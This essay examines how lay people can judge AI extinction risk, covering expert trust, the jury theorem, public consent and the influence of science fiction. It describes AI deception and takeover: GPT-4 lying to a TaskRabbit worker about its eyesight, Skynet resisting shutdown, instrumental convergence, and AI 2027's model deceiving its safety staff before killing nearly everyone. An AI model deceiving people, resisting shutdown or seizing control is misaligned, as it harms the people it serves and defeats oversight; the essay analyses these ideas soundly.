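Some of Anderson's tests match Goldman's, such as checking for conflicts of interest and whether someone answers critics. A lay person should also ask whether someone has done research in the field itself, since a scientist from a distant field may know little more than she does. She should also look for misleading statistics and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Suppose someone who denies evolution hears about a series of fossils leading from land animals to whales and merely repeats that there are no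 transitional fossils. A lay person can tell that he has not answered the evidence, even if she knows nothing about fossils.

Once a lay person has found trustworthy experts, she should look for a consensus among them in surveys, research reviews and statements by scientific academies. Anderson advised accepting a consensus if there is one and suspending judgement if there isn't.

She tried the tests on climate change, using only what a person with a high school education could find through a simple web search. Wikipedia led her to a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to global warming. It also led her to a petition against this view with 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates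 in climate science, it found one active researcher among them.

But Anderson admitted that many people who could apply these tests do not. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans who thought that most scientists believed in global warming fell from 65% to 50%, while the scientists grew more confident. She blamed misleading news reports, social circles divided by party, and "cultural cognition", the tendency to trust experts whose conclusions suit one's own values.

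In an experiment she cites, Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong credentials of supposed climate experts. Among people with egalitarian and communal values, 89% accepted one as a trustworthy expert if he called global warming a high risk, but only 51% did if he called it a low risk. Among people with hierarchical and individualist values, 23% did if he called it a high risk and 86% if he called it a low risk.

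AI is a harder case than climate change because the researchers who know the newest systems best have a conflict of interest. Anderson also counts it against scientists if they take their ideas to the press or politicians before making their case to other experts, and people on every side of the AI debate do this. A lay person can still use her tests to spot someone who ignores every reply, but may be left with few experts to trust.

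### Whose values shape the study of extinction

Experts who pass all of Anderson's tests may still share assumptions that most people do not. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) made this complaint about the academic field that studies human extinction and other global catastrophes. They argued that the dominant view in the field was a "techno-utopian approach" that combined three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond the present human form. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. Strong longtermists hold that, in some situations, people ought to do whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

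These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction and any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would qualify, as would a nuclear war that soon killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspected that many people would find it strange to equate the two.

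Cremer and Kemp had limited evidence about what people believe. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Nobody knew how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas. Cremer and Kemp also pointed out that much of the field's money came from technology billionaires. Their examples included the Future of Life Institute, which began with $10 million from Elon Musk and has since said that superintelligence should not be developed without "strong public buy-in".

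Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unusual view can be correct, but they thought it risky to rely on a single one when nobody knows which moral theory is right. They wanted researchers to study the public's moral intuitions and make their policy advice more democratic. Their criticism counts against letting the field alone decide what everyone else should sacrifice to prevent extinction. It does not show that AI is safe, because a parent who has never heard of longtermism still has every reason to fear a technology that might kill her children.

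### The jury theorem and the shared story

A more ambitious argument for participation rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and votes independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

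For example, if 101 people vote and each has a 55% chance of being right, about 56 of them will be right on average, and a majority needs only 51. The number of correct votes varies between groups, with a standard deviation of about 5, so most groups reach 51. The majority has an 84% chance of being right, which rises to about 99.9% with 1,001 voters. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority of 101 is right 16% of the time.

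The theorem depends on people making different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Suppose that 30 of the 101 take their answer from the same film and the other 71 judge for themselves. The majority will then almost always give the film's answer. If the film is right, a correct majority needs only 21 votes from the 71 and is almost certain to get them. If the film is wrong, it needs 51 of the 71, which happens about three times in a thousand.

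The last column of this table assumes that the story, like an ordinary voter, has a 55% chance of being right:

| Voters who copy the story | Majority is right if the story is right | Majority is right if the story is wrong | Majority is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 98% | 46% | 75% |
| 20 | over 99% | 9% | 59% |
| 30 | over 99% | 0.3% | 55% |

With 30 copiers, the group does no better than one person. The copiers are a minority, and each is as likely to be right as anyone else, but they make the group less accurate because they are all wrong at the same time.

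Fiction could weaken this argument because millions of people have seen the same few films about AI. If they took their opinions from *The Terminator*, their agreement would be as little evidence as the agreement among followers of Goldman's guru. Real audiences are less uniform than the 30 copiers. A film may influence its viewers only slightly, and films that influence them in different directions may partly offset one another. Specialists can have the same problem if they learned from the same books or work for the same few companies.

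The theorem also requires lay people to do better than chance at predicting whether AI will escape human control, and nobody has shown that they do. It doesn't apply to the question of how much risk to accept, because that question has no right answer for a majority to find.

### Would an uninformed public be manipulated?

Companies and campaigners have the money and the motive to supply the story that people copy. Anderson notes that fossil fuel industries funded much of climate change denial, and that a substantial part of the American public trusted it over the scientific consensus. Opinion on AI may also depend on how pollsters ask about it. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five differently worded national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The wording may not explain the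 whole gap, but someone who wants a particular number can look for a question that produces it.

The danger of manipulation is a good reason not to let raw public opinion settle the question. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to specialists and officials, because lobbyists can influence them too and have fewer people to persuade.

It also does not defeat the argument from consent. A patient who has heard lies about an operation still has the right to decide, and her doctor has a duty to correct them. But doctors need informed consent, and the same standard should apply to "public buy-in". A company that won approval for superintelligence through misleading advertising would not have obtained informed consent.

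Anderson agrees with the philosopher John Dewey that "the cure for the ailments of democracy is more democracy". Dewey meant a better culture of public discussion as well as more voting. Mini-publics, such as citizens' panels, are one attempt at this.

### Letting the public set ends and experts choose means

A natural compromise is to let the public set the goals and experts decide how to meet them. Voters or their representatives would decide how much risk is acceptable and which decisions must stay with people. Experts would work out how to test AI systems and which rules would keep them within those limits.

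Specialists could estimate the probability *p* that a new system causes a catastrophe, while the public decides how bad the loss *L* from a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit *B* if there is none. Releasing the system does more good than harm on average if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means that *p* must be less than *B* / (*B* + *L*). If people consider the loss 99 times as large as the benefit, they should accept a risk of up to 1%, but if they consider it 999,999 times as large, they should accept no more than one in a million.

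In practice the two jobs are hard to separate. Suppose a model behaves suspiciously in one test out of a thousand. Evaluators have to decide whether to treat this as a warning or a fluke, and as with Douglas's emergency doctors, the decision depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Under the compromise, the public should make that judgement, but the evaluators may make it in a technical report that few voters will read. Anderson accepts that values can have a proper role in science, especially applied science, and says ordinary people are entitled to criticise scientists who rely on bad values.

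Choosing how to reach a goal also involves values. A government might enforce a ban on superintelligence by inspecting large data centres or by monitoring every computer in the country. Engineers can say which would work better, but not whether the extra safety is worth the loss of privacy. Cremer and Kemp worried that people trying to prevent extinction would use that aim to justify dangerous measures. Voters may also change their goals when they learn what they would have to give up to achieve them. Someone who wants humans to make all major decisions might reconsider after hearing how many lives an AI doctor could save.

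The Statement on Superintelligence has the same problem. Its two conditions depend on each other, though it seems to leave scientists to judge whether superintelligence would be safe and the public to judge whether to have it. Scientists cannot agree that anyone will develop it "safely" until they know how much risk counts as safe. They would have to ask the public, which would need their risk estimates before it could answer.

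## The case that science fiction misleads the public

Voters deciding how much risk from AI to accept have to imagine what could go wrong, and many will draw on films to do so. Yudkowsky reported in 2007 that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, the first thing he heard more than half the time was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He accused people who reason from such stories of "generalizing from fictional evidence", which means treating invented events as if they were observed cases.

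### Why a story is a poor forecast

Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

1. Storytelling is not forecasting. Even the most careful science fiction writer has to entertain readers, and a likely future may be a dull one.
2. A story follows a single path. A forecaster can give one outcome a 60% chance and another 40%, but a novelist has to choose one of them and describe it in detail.
3. A remembered film selects the hypothesis. People ask whether AI will behave as it did in the film before they have any reason to single out that possibility.
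4. The film also frames the debate as "us against them". People ask who would win the war, and forget to ask what kinds of mind engineers could build or how the outcome depends on choices made early on.

To illustrate the second step, he wrote a parody in a style nobody would want to read for a whole novel. In it, a man boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%.

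SF Encyclopedia's *Prediction* says the public's most widespread false belief about science fiction is that it is "a literature of prediction." Very few science fiction writers have claimed to predict anything, but fans celebrate whenever one of them guesses correctly, as H. G. Wells did with the tank. Anyone who counts only the correct guesses will find the genre's record impressive.

In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky wrote that journalists treat *Terminator* as if it had really happened on a distant planet and could easily happen on Earth. He did not think that audiences believe the films are true. The nuclear war in them begins on 29 August 1997, and nobody who had seen them hid in a fallout shelter that day. He also described the opposite mistake of being too little moved by history, even though it did happen.

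Yudkowsky once caught himself reasoning from fiction. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent, because the most advanced character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that this character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character, whose intelligence Vinge had chosen, perhaps for the sake of the plot.

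### How a film chooses the question

Yudkowsky explained the third step with information theory. Evidence is worth one "bit" if it is twice as likely to turn up when a claim is true as when it is false, so each bit doubles the odds that the claim is true. In Goldman's example, the expert's opinion multiplied a novice's odds by four, which makes it worth two bits.

Suppose that a very specific claim about the future starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million million million million million. The odds improve as evidence comes in:

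| Bits of evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | practically zero |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 103 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 108 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

If a claim needs 100 bits of evidence to become as likely as not, it is still probably false after 98 bits, but a few more would make it nearly certain. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this claim rather than the many others someone could have made. A person who begins by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that step. She may settle on a cautious-sounding answer such as 5%, but that would be reasonable only if she already had almost 96 bits of evidence, and she has only a film.

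The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and it suits only a very detailed claim, such as the plot of *The Matrix*. The claim that people will lose control of AI covers a vast number of different futures, so it is far more probable before any evidence is considered. Someone could also get an idea from a film and then look for evidence, and that evidence would count as much as if the idea had come from a textbook. The film does harm when people accept its ideas without looking for evidence.

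### Ten likely details, one unlikely story

Details can make a story feel real, but each one is another way for the story to be wrong. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Suppose that every event in the plot of *The Terminator* is 80% likely, given everything before it. That estimate is generous, especially for time travel, yet the probability of the whole plot still falls by a fifth with each event.

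| Event | Chance that the story is right so far |
|---|---|
| The military puts a computer in charge of its defences | 80% |
| The computer starts to think for itself | 64% |
| It decides that all people are a threat | 51% |
| It starts a nuclear war | 41% |
| Some people survive | 33% |
| It builds robots to hunt them down | 26% |
| The survivors organise a resistance | 21% |
| The resistance wins | 17% |
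| The computer gets hold of a time machine | 13% |
| It sends a robot back to kill the leader's mother | 11% |

A viewer who finds each event plausible may not notice that the whole story has only an 11% chance of happening. A short label makes this easier to miss, since someone who asks whether "Skynet" could happen is asking about ten assumptions at once.

Multiplying the probabilities of a plot's details is a good way to reject that plot, but it does not measure AI risk in general. In the same table, the first three events have a 51% chance of all happening, and they would be alarming enough without the time machine. There may also be many other ways to lose control of AI. If there were fifty different stories, each with a 1% chance, and no two of them could both come true, the chance that one of them would is 50%.

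### Which futures make good stories

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called a related problem "good-story bias". If television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, he argued, people will overrate scenarios that make good stories and underrate those that do not. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. He thought this scenario, though no fun to watch, might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

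To correct for the bias, Bostrom advised people to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. They should then worry less about robot wars and more about disasters too dull for a film, and they might end up more worried about extinction overall. If films distort expectations as he described, the public could be too calm about AI as well as afraid of the wrong thing.

In *Biases Of Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson listed more ways in which stories differ from life. He drew on a manual by a writing teacher who told a student that his characters were dull because he had taken them from real people. Fictional characters have simpler motives than real people and are quicker to fight for what they want. Their plans decide what happens, while in life much depends on chance and large social forces. Hanson added that stories reward good people more often than life does.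 He was not writing about AI, but his list describes *The Terminator* well. A real AI disaster might have no villain and instead result from several companies rushing and a fault that nobody noticed.

The physicist and science fiction author John Cramer, whom Hanson quoted in 2006, described problems specific to stories about the future. There is no suspense if a technology is too powerful, and readers get lost if the world is too strange. A novel can follow only a few people, while thousands shape a real technological revolution. Authors also cannot write characters much more intelligent than themselves, which is a serious handicap in a story about superintelligence.

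At least one of fiction's distortions has been measured. Acerbi's *The ordeal simulation hypothesis* describes a study that coded the deaths in hundreds of Wikipedia summaries of novels. About 19,000 of every 100,000 characters died, compared with 100 to 200 of every 100,000 American adults each year. The gap was widest for deaths that somebody caused, which were more than 400 times as common in novels as in life, while natural deaths were about 19 times as common. Summaries probably leave out many minor characters who survive, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, novels seem to exaggerate deliberate harm far more than other causes of death, and harm by a hostile AI would be deliberate.

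Hanson's *Overcoming Fiction* suggests countering such biases with films that retell famous stories so that audiences reach a different conclusion. In his version of *E.T.*, the lovable alien would be scouting for an invasion. By Bostrom's reasoning, a corrected *Terminator* might last five minutes and end with everyone dying without knowing what had happened.

Good-story bias is hard to apply, however, because people disagree about which stories are good. Bostrom thought extinction was too dull for the cinema, but Fast Company's *Will AI wipe out humanity?* calls AI annihilation "a story engineered to go viral". Both could be right, since a headline needs only one shocking line and doesn't have to sustain suspense for two hours as a film does. Readers who want to correct their intuitions would have to know whether they came from films or headlines.

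Bostrom's argument also depends on his assumption that fiction shapes people's sense of what is realistic. Only studies of audiences can test this assumption. He admitted that the evidence on how people misjudge risk was ambiguous. For example, about three quarters of motorists thought they were safer than the typical driver, but studies had conflicting results on whether the public overestimates common dangers.

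### Fearing hatred and dismissing arguments

Science fiction can lead people into two opposite errors about AI. Some fear a conscious machine that hates them, while others dismiss serious arguments because they recognise something from a film.

Eden blamed blockbusters for much of this confusion and called their version of the idea "pulp 'singularities'". He thought popular films had turned the Singularity into a new version of the golem tale, with humanity struggling against an army of hostile robots. Critics then attacked film plots and believed they had refuted the theory. Some even attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. The theorists were partly to blame. Eden noted that philosophers and scientists, including Stephen Hawking, had used films to explain what they meant.

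The theory that these critics missed does not assume that a superintelligence would hate people. Eden quotes an example from Bostrom in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake and build a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the whole earth into paperclip factories, and people die because they are in the way. Eden compares this to the extinction of the sea mink, which hunters wiped out without wanting to exterminate it.

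Correcting one misconception about AI can lead to another. Suppose someone fears, from watching films, that AI will come to hate people, and an expert explains that software has no feelings. She may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. But the paperclip argument does not depend on the machine having feelings, so the expert's explanation does not answer it.

People who never watch science fiction may still pick up its ideas about AI from the news. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of communication, complains of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. The article cites a Columbia University study of coverage from 2023, which found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions of the new chatbots.

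### Do extinction stories reveal more about their tellers?

Some critics go further than Eden and call the experts' own warnings storytelling. Amanda Gefter argued in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that tales of AI that wants to survive and manipulate people reveal more about humans than about language models, the systems behind chatbots.

Her opening example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In his account, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. The model went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. One of the presenters called this "terrifying".

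Gefter called Harari's account "wildly misleading". According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a blog post on the testers' own records, the testers gave the model the details of a debit card with $250 on it and the task of getting a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service. GPT-4 therefore did not come up with the idea of recruiting someone. Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) describes the episode as a fictional story about an AI that tricks a human. In this account, GPT-4 generated half of the story, one of the testers narrated, and the worker unknowingly spoke a few lines.

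Gefter is right that Harari left out the most important facts. But GPT-4 did produce the lie about its eyesight, and it denied to the worker that it was a machine. The Crooked Timber post considers a further argument, that an AI which acted out a takeover of the world perfectly, to the end, would have taken over the world. The post rejects this argument as confused because it ignores how unlikely mere mimicry is to get that far. That objection is reasonable, but it is a claim about what AI can do, so tests of AI systems can support or undermine it. Tests of a model from 2023 are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

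Boudry makes a similar objection in *What Does AI Want?*. He thinks nearly all takeover scenarios assume, without argument, that AI will be an agent with unified goals "just like us", which makes it easy to imagine AI as selfish and aggressive too. Shalizi (2025) complains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* that even academics debate AI "on the level of myths" about created minds. He prefers to think of large models as a cultural technology, like writing or print, that gives people access to what others have written. If they are right, the paperclip machine is a mistake about engineering, because nothing in such systems would pursue a single goal so relentlessly. Whether they are right depends on how companies build AI, and can be settled without explaining why the stories appeal to people.

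Public alarm about AI began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss such figures. The science writer Philip Ball responded to the alarm in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which focused on who gains from such predictions.

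Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims came from. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He says it presents its engineers as geniuses whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that warnings of extinction make those inventions seem even more powerful. He therefore thinks critics should challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (2026), he similarly complains that the industry's utopian hopes are "cribbed from science fiction". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, and that technologists who use it draw on their audiences' familiarity with science fiction.

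Companies may well profit from seeming to control the world's fate, but the history does not fit the claim, in the subtitle of Ball's essay, that the industry "imposed" the story of extinction. Turing was already predicting in 1951 that machines would take control, and Good was writing about extinction in 1998, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some of the people who now tell the story are also trying to shut the industry down. Yudkowsky, for example, wants companies to stop developing advanced AI, so he is unlikely to be telling it on their behalf.

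Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a different reason for suspicion, which is that people have predicted technological doom for as long as anyone alive can remember. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each supposed to destroy civilization, and none has. This record is evidence against habitually expecting the worst, but it is weaker evidence against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. For this reason, Bostrom warned against treating humanity's survival so far as proof that it is hard to wipe out. The record is stronger evidence against predictions of a collapse with survivors, who could have reported it.

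### Whether resemblance to fiction counts against a claim

People usually answer "that's just science fiction" by saying that a claim's resemblance to a story is no evidence against it. Resemblance would count against a claim only if false claims resembled science fiction more often than true ones did. Writers have imagined so many futures that almost any big change in technology will resemble some story. Wells, for example, wrote about armoured fighting machines before the tank was invented.

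Yudkowsky argues that films are not evidence. If he is right, watching one should neither raise nor lower a viewer's estimate of the risk from AI. Someone who dismisses AI risk because of *The Terminator* has let the film influence her as much as someone who fears AI because of it.

Yudkowsky has since opened himself to criticism by using science fiction in his own work. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI will kill everyone unless development stops. According to a review in The Spectator Australia, each chapter opens with a parable, and the middle of the book is a science fiction scenario about an invented AI company. The subtitle of James Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025), a review in the British *Spectator*, calls the book partly "third-rate sci-fi". By the standard that Yudkowsky set in 2007, even a vivid scenario adds no evidence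 that AI will cause extinction, though a badly written one would not refute the book's other arguments.

The origin of a belief does matter when people rely on testimony. If many AI researchers feared extinction mainly because of novels they read as teenagers, anyone able to follow their arguments could still judge those arguments on their merits. But the researchers' agreement would be weak evidence for a novice, like the agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru. Philip Ball's question about where the claims come from is therefore most useful to people who cannot follow the arguments.

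## The case that science fiction helps people think about AI

Yudkowsky, who warned people not to reason from films, got one of his central ideas from writing a science fiction story. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that in 2002 he still understood intelligence mainly by contrasting human thought with natural selection. Then he began writing a story about a physical effect that forces a certain outcome, and so forces whatever has to happen before it. The effect had no mind and had not evolved, but it still steered events. This third example helped him see that each was an "optimization process", which squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

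Yudkowsky then looked again at an AI he had designed in 1997 and realised that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He had missed this for six years. He found it embarrassing that the idea came from fiction, but he had taken a concept from the story and applied it to a real design, without treating the story as evidence.

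Most defenders of science fiction think it helps people reason. They can hold this view and still accept that a film is no evidence about the future.

### New ideas without new evidence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about rationality, answered Yudkowsky this way in *fictional evidence vs fictional insight*. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no use for novels, because it would already have considered every possibility. People have limited time and imagination, so they often overlook possibilities that deserve some weight, and fiction can correct that mistake. Dai credited a single work from 1992 with several life-shaping insights.

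The mistake matters because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose one person gives no chance to the idea that an AI might deceive its makers, while another has read about the idea in a novel and gives it 1%. Both then see ten bits of real evidence for it, which multiplies the odds by 1,024. The second person's odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, or 91%. The first person's stay at zero, because zero times 1,024 is zero. The novel was not part of the evidence, but without it the second person might not have recognized what the evidence supported.

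One reader objected that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis, not from storytelling. That is a good reason for researchers not to rely on novels, but it is less helpful to a lay person, who has probably seen the film and may never read the analysis.

### A robot that runs in circles

Some stories work as thought experiments. The author sets up a few rules, and readers follow them to a result they did not expect. Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942) is a good example because the robot has no fault and no bad intentions.

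The robot, Speedy, has three built-in laws. It must not harm people or let them come to harm. It must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Two engineers on Mercury send Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive, and it doesn't come back. They find it circling the selenium pool.

The engineers work out the reason. One of them gave the order casually, so it has little force, and Speedy's makers had strengthened its drive to protect itself because it was expensive. Speedy approaches the pool until the danger there outweighs the order, then retreats until the order outweighs the danger.

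Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 5, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 100 divided by its distance from the pool in metres. The two balance at 20 metres, so Speedy stays there. A more urgent order, with a strength of 50, would have brought it to within 2 metres. The engineers try to force it to return by making the pool more dangerous, but that only moves the balance point. Finally, one of them walks out into the deadly heat, and the first law overrides everything else.

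Each law is sensible, and so was the decision to protect an expensive machine, yet together they nearly kill two people. Speedy also doesn't know that their lives depend on the selenium, because nobody told it. This doesn't prove that real AI will behave like Speedy. Companies don't build AI with three laws, and Asimov chose the strengths of the laws to make his plot work. But the story doesn't have to be true to show readers that safe-looking rules can combine badly.

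Fiction can also help with questions of value, where there is nothing to forecast. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people spend years raising digital creatures almost like children. The company that made the creatures closes, and their virtual world becomes obsolete. The owners need money to move them to a new one, and a firm that wants to sell such creatures as sexual partners offers to pay. Chiang makes readers consider what people would owe to a mind they had created if a software update could leave it stranded.

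However, his readers will probably assume that the creatures are conscious, which may be a habit of the genre. In *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that almost all fictional robots who talk fluently are conscious. A story has more at stake if its robots are conscious. It is also nearly impossible for a film to show a character who acts conscious but isn't, and a novelist would have to keep reminding readers. Schwitzgebel thinks science fiction will have served its readers badly if real AI turns out not to be conscious.

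### A hundred futures instead of one

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about fictional evidence argued that people who read no science fiction are especially prone to absurdity bias, the tendency to dismiss a possibility because it sounds strange. On this view, they imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, whereas someone who has read about a hundred different futures knows that others are possible. The commenter added that the alternative to reading science fiction is often "spontaneously reinventing really bad science fiction."

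The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson makes a similar claim. He describes a reader who expects the future to resemble whichever science fiction novel she has just finished. After enough novels, she sees that many futures are possible and that people can help choose among them. Robinson concludes that science fiction readers are better prepared than other people for whatever happens.

Schwitzgebel finds this plausible but isn't convinced. It is a psychological claim that could be tested, though with difficulty. Similar claims have disappointed him before. His own research has repeatedly found that ethics professors behave about as well as other people of similar background, though one might expect studying ethics to improve behaviour. Science fiction might even make readers overconfident in a picture of the future shaped more by the needs of a plot than by what is likely.

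One of Schwitzgebel's readers replied that Robinson doesn't need any of the stories to be accurate. If the stories vary enough, people who read them will be less surprised when the future is strange in some other way. But the same reader noticed that stories about AI are less varied than they look. Most have either one godlike computer or a few robots that live among people for years. Real AI already runs as enormous numbers of copies, many lasting only for a short task. A person could read a hundred novels without encountering this, because a few long-lived characters are easier to write about.

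In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) explains why so many science fiction writers might leave out the same things. They have to entertain, and they are under pressure to give AI a body because a robot is easier to picture than an algorithm. Readers give most of their attention to a few popular works, so less familiar perspectives get little attention. Hardly anyone holds a novelist responsible for misleading people about the future. Avin nevertheless calls fiction a rich source of ideas, and notes that experts who try to predict the future of AI have also done badly.

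### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Stories also give people a way to talk about AI risk. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* (2023), Drezner argued that experts and ordinary people both use films because history contains very few events resembling the end of the world. The rapper Snoop Dogg responded to Hinton's warning about AI by asking whether he was in a movie, and the investor Ian Hogarth referred to *Jurassic Park* in the *Financial Times*. Drezner was surprised only that people did not mention *The Terminator* more often.

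The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug disagrees with the many people who worry about AI and wish nobody would mention *The Terminator*. The film rests on the same two ideas as the serious argument, that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Anyone who has seen the film already understands both, so experts who begin by rejecting the comparison make their listeners feel stupid and throw away a useful starting point.

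The danger that theorists describe doesn't depend on a machine hating people, and skluug argues, against the critics' usual objection, that the plot of *Terminator* doesn't either. A character in the first film explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the sequel, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Theorists call the underlying idea instrumental convergence. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. HAL turns on its crew for much the same reason in *2001*. The critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

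skluug accepts some other objections. The time travel is silly, though nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about that. Skynet is also strangely unimpressive for a superior intelligence, since people have a chance of beating it. On this point skluug thinks experts should say that the real danger is worse than *The Terminator*, rather than unlike it.

Efforts to avoid comparing AI risk to science fiction have also caused confusion. The news site Vox published an article saying that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. The article drew on a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. The journalist took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano later explained that he had meant power in general, and that control of the military was a central example.

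The comparison to *The Terminator* is fair as far as motive goes, and it's a mistake to tell people that Skynet hates them. But the film explains why Skynet attacked in a few sentences, and most of its running time shows a metal skeleton with a gun. Someone who remembers the skeleton may want a ban on armed robots, which would do little to stop an AI that worked through bank accounts and hired helpers. So "yes, like *The Terminator*" is a good first answer only if the speaker has a chance to say more. Surveys of viewers could show whether audiences remember the motive or the robot.

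skluug also hopes that films could build public support for safety work, as they may have done with asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* made a splash just as American efforts to track asteroids were gaining support. But a comet had recently hit Jupiter, and the news had covered it, so people had seen a real impact as well as two invented ones. Ord himself was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

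### *AI 2027* and the chances of a single story

In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, Carrico (2008) accused futurists of writing science fiction without the characters or the suspense and presenting it as social science. He suspected that futurists looked down on novelists because they were competing with them for the same readers and wrote worse. He made an exception for Jamais Cascio, who always offered several scenarios and never called any of them a prediction.

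Since then, some people who worry about AI have started to write openly in story form. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Alexander is a popular blogger. The group wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each stage what would probably happen next. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments and react to one another's moves. Avin recommends this kind of role-play over fiction because several people with different knowledge have to make the story work.

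The main character, in effect, is an invented company called OpenBrain, which uses each AI it builds to speed up research on the next:

1. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal one of its models.
2. By March, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Research on better methods goes only about four times as fast, because the copies still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.
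3. By September, a later model is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that it has been deceiving them.
4. The news leaks, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the model or slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee presses on, and a later AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down, and people keep control of AI, though a very small group holds most of the power. *AI 2027* is a better guide than most films in at least one respect, because readers see that the outcome depends on a decision. But the two endings aren't necessarily equally likely, and both follow from the same first half.

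The title has misled people about what the authors believed. When they published the story, 2027 was their single most likely year for such powerful AI, but they thought it would probably take longer. These invented figures show how both can be true:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
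| Later or never | 48% | – |

Suppose someone believes that no single year is more likely than 2027 for AI to arrive, but that there is a 75% chance it arrives later or not at all. If they had to set a story in one year, they would reasonably choose 2027 and expect to be wrong. The full plot is even less likely because it also requires the theft, the leak and the committee.

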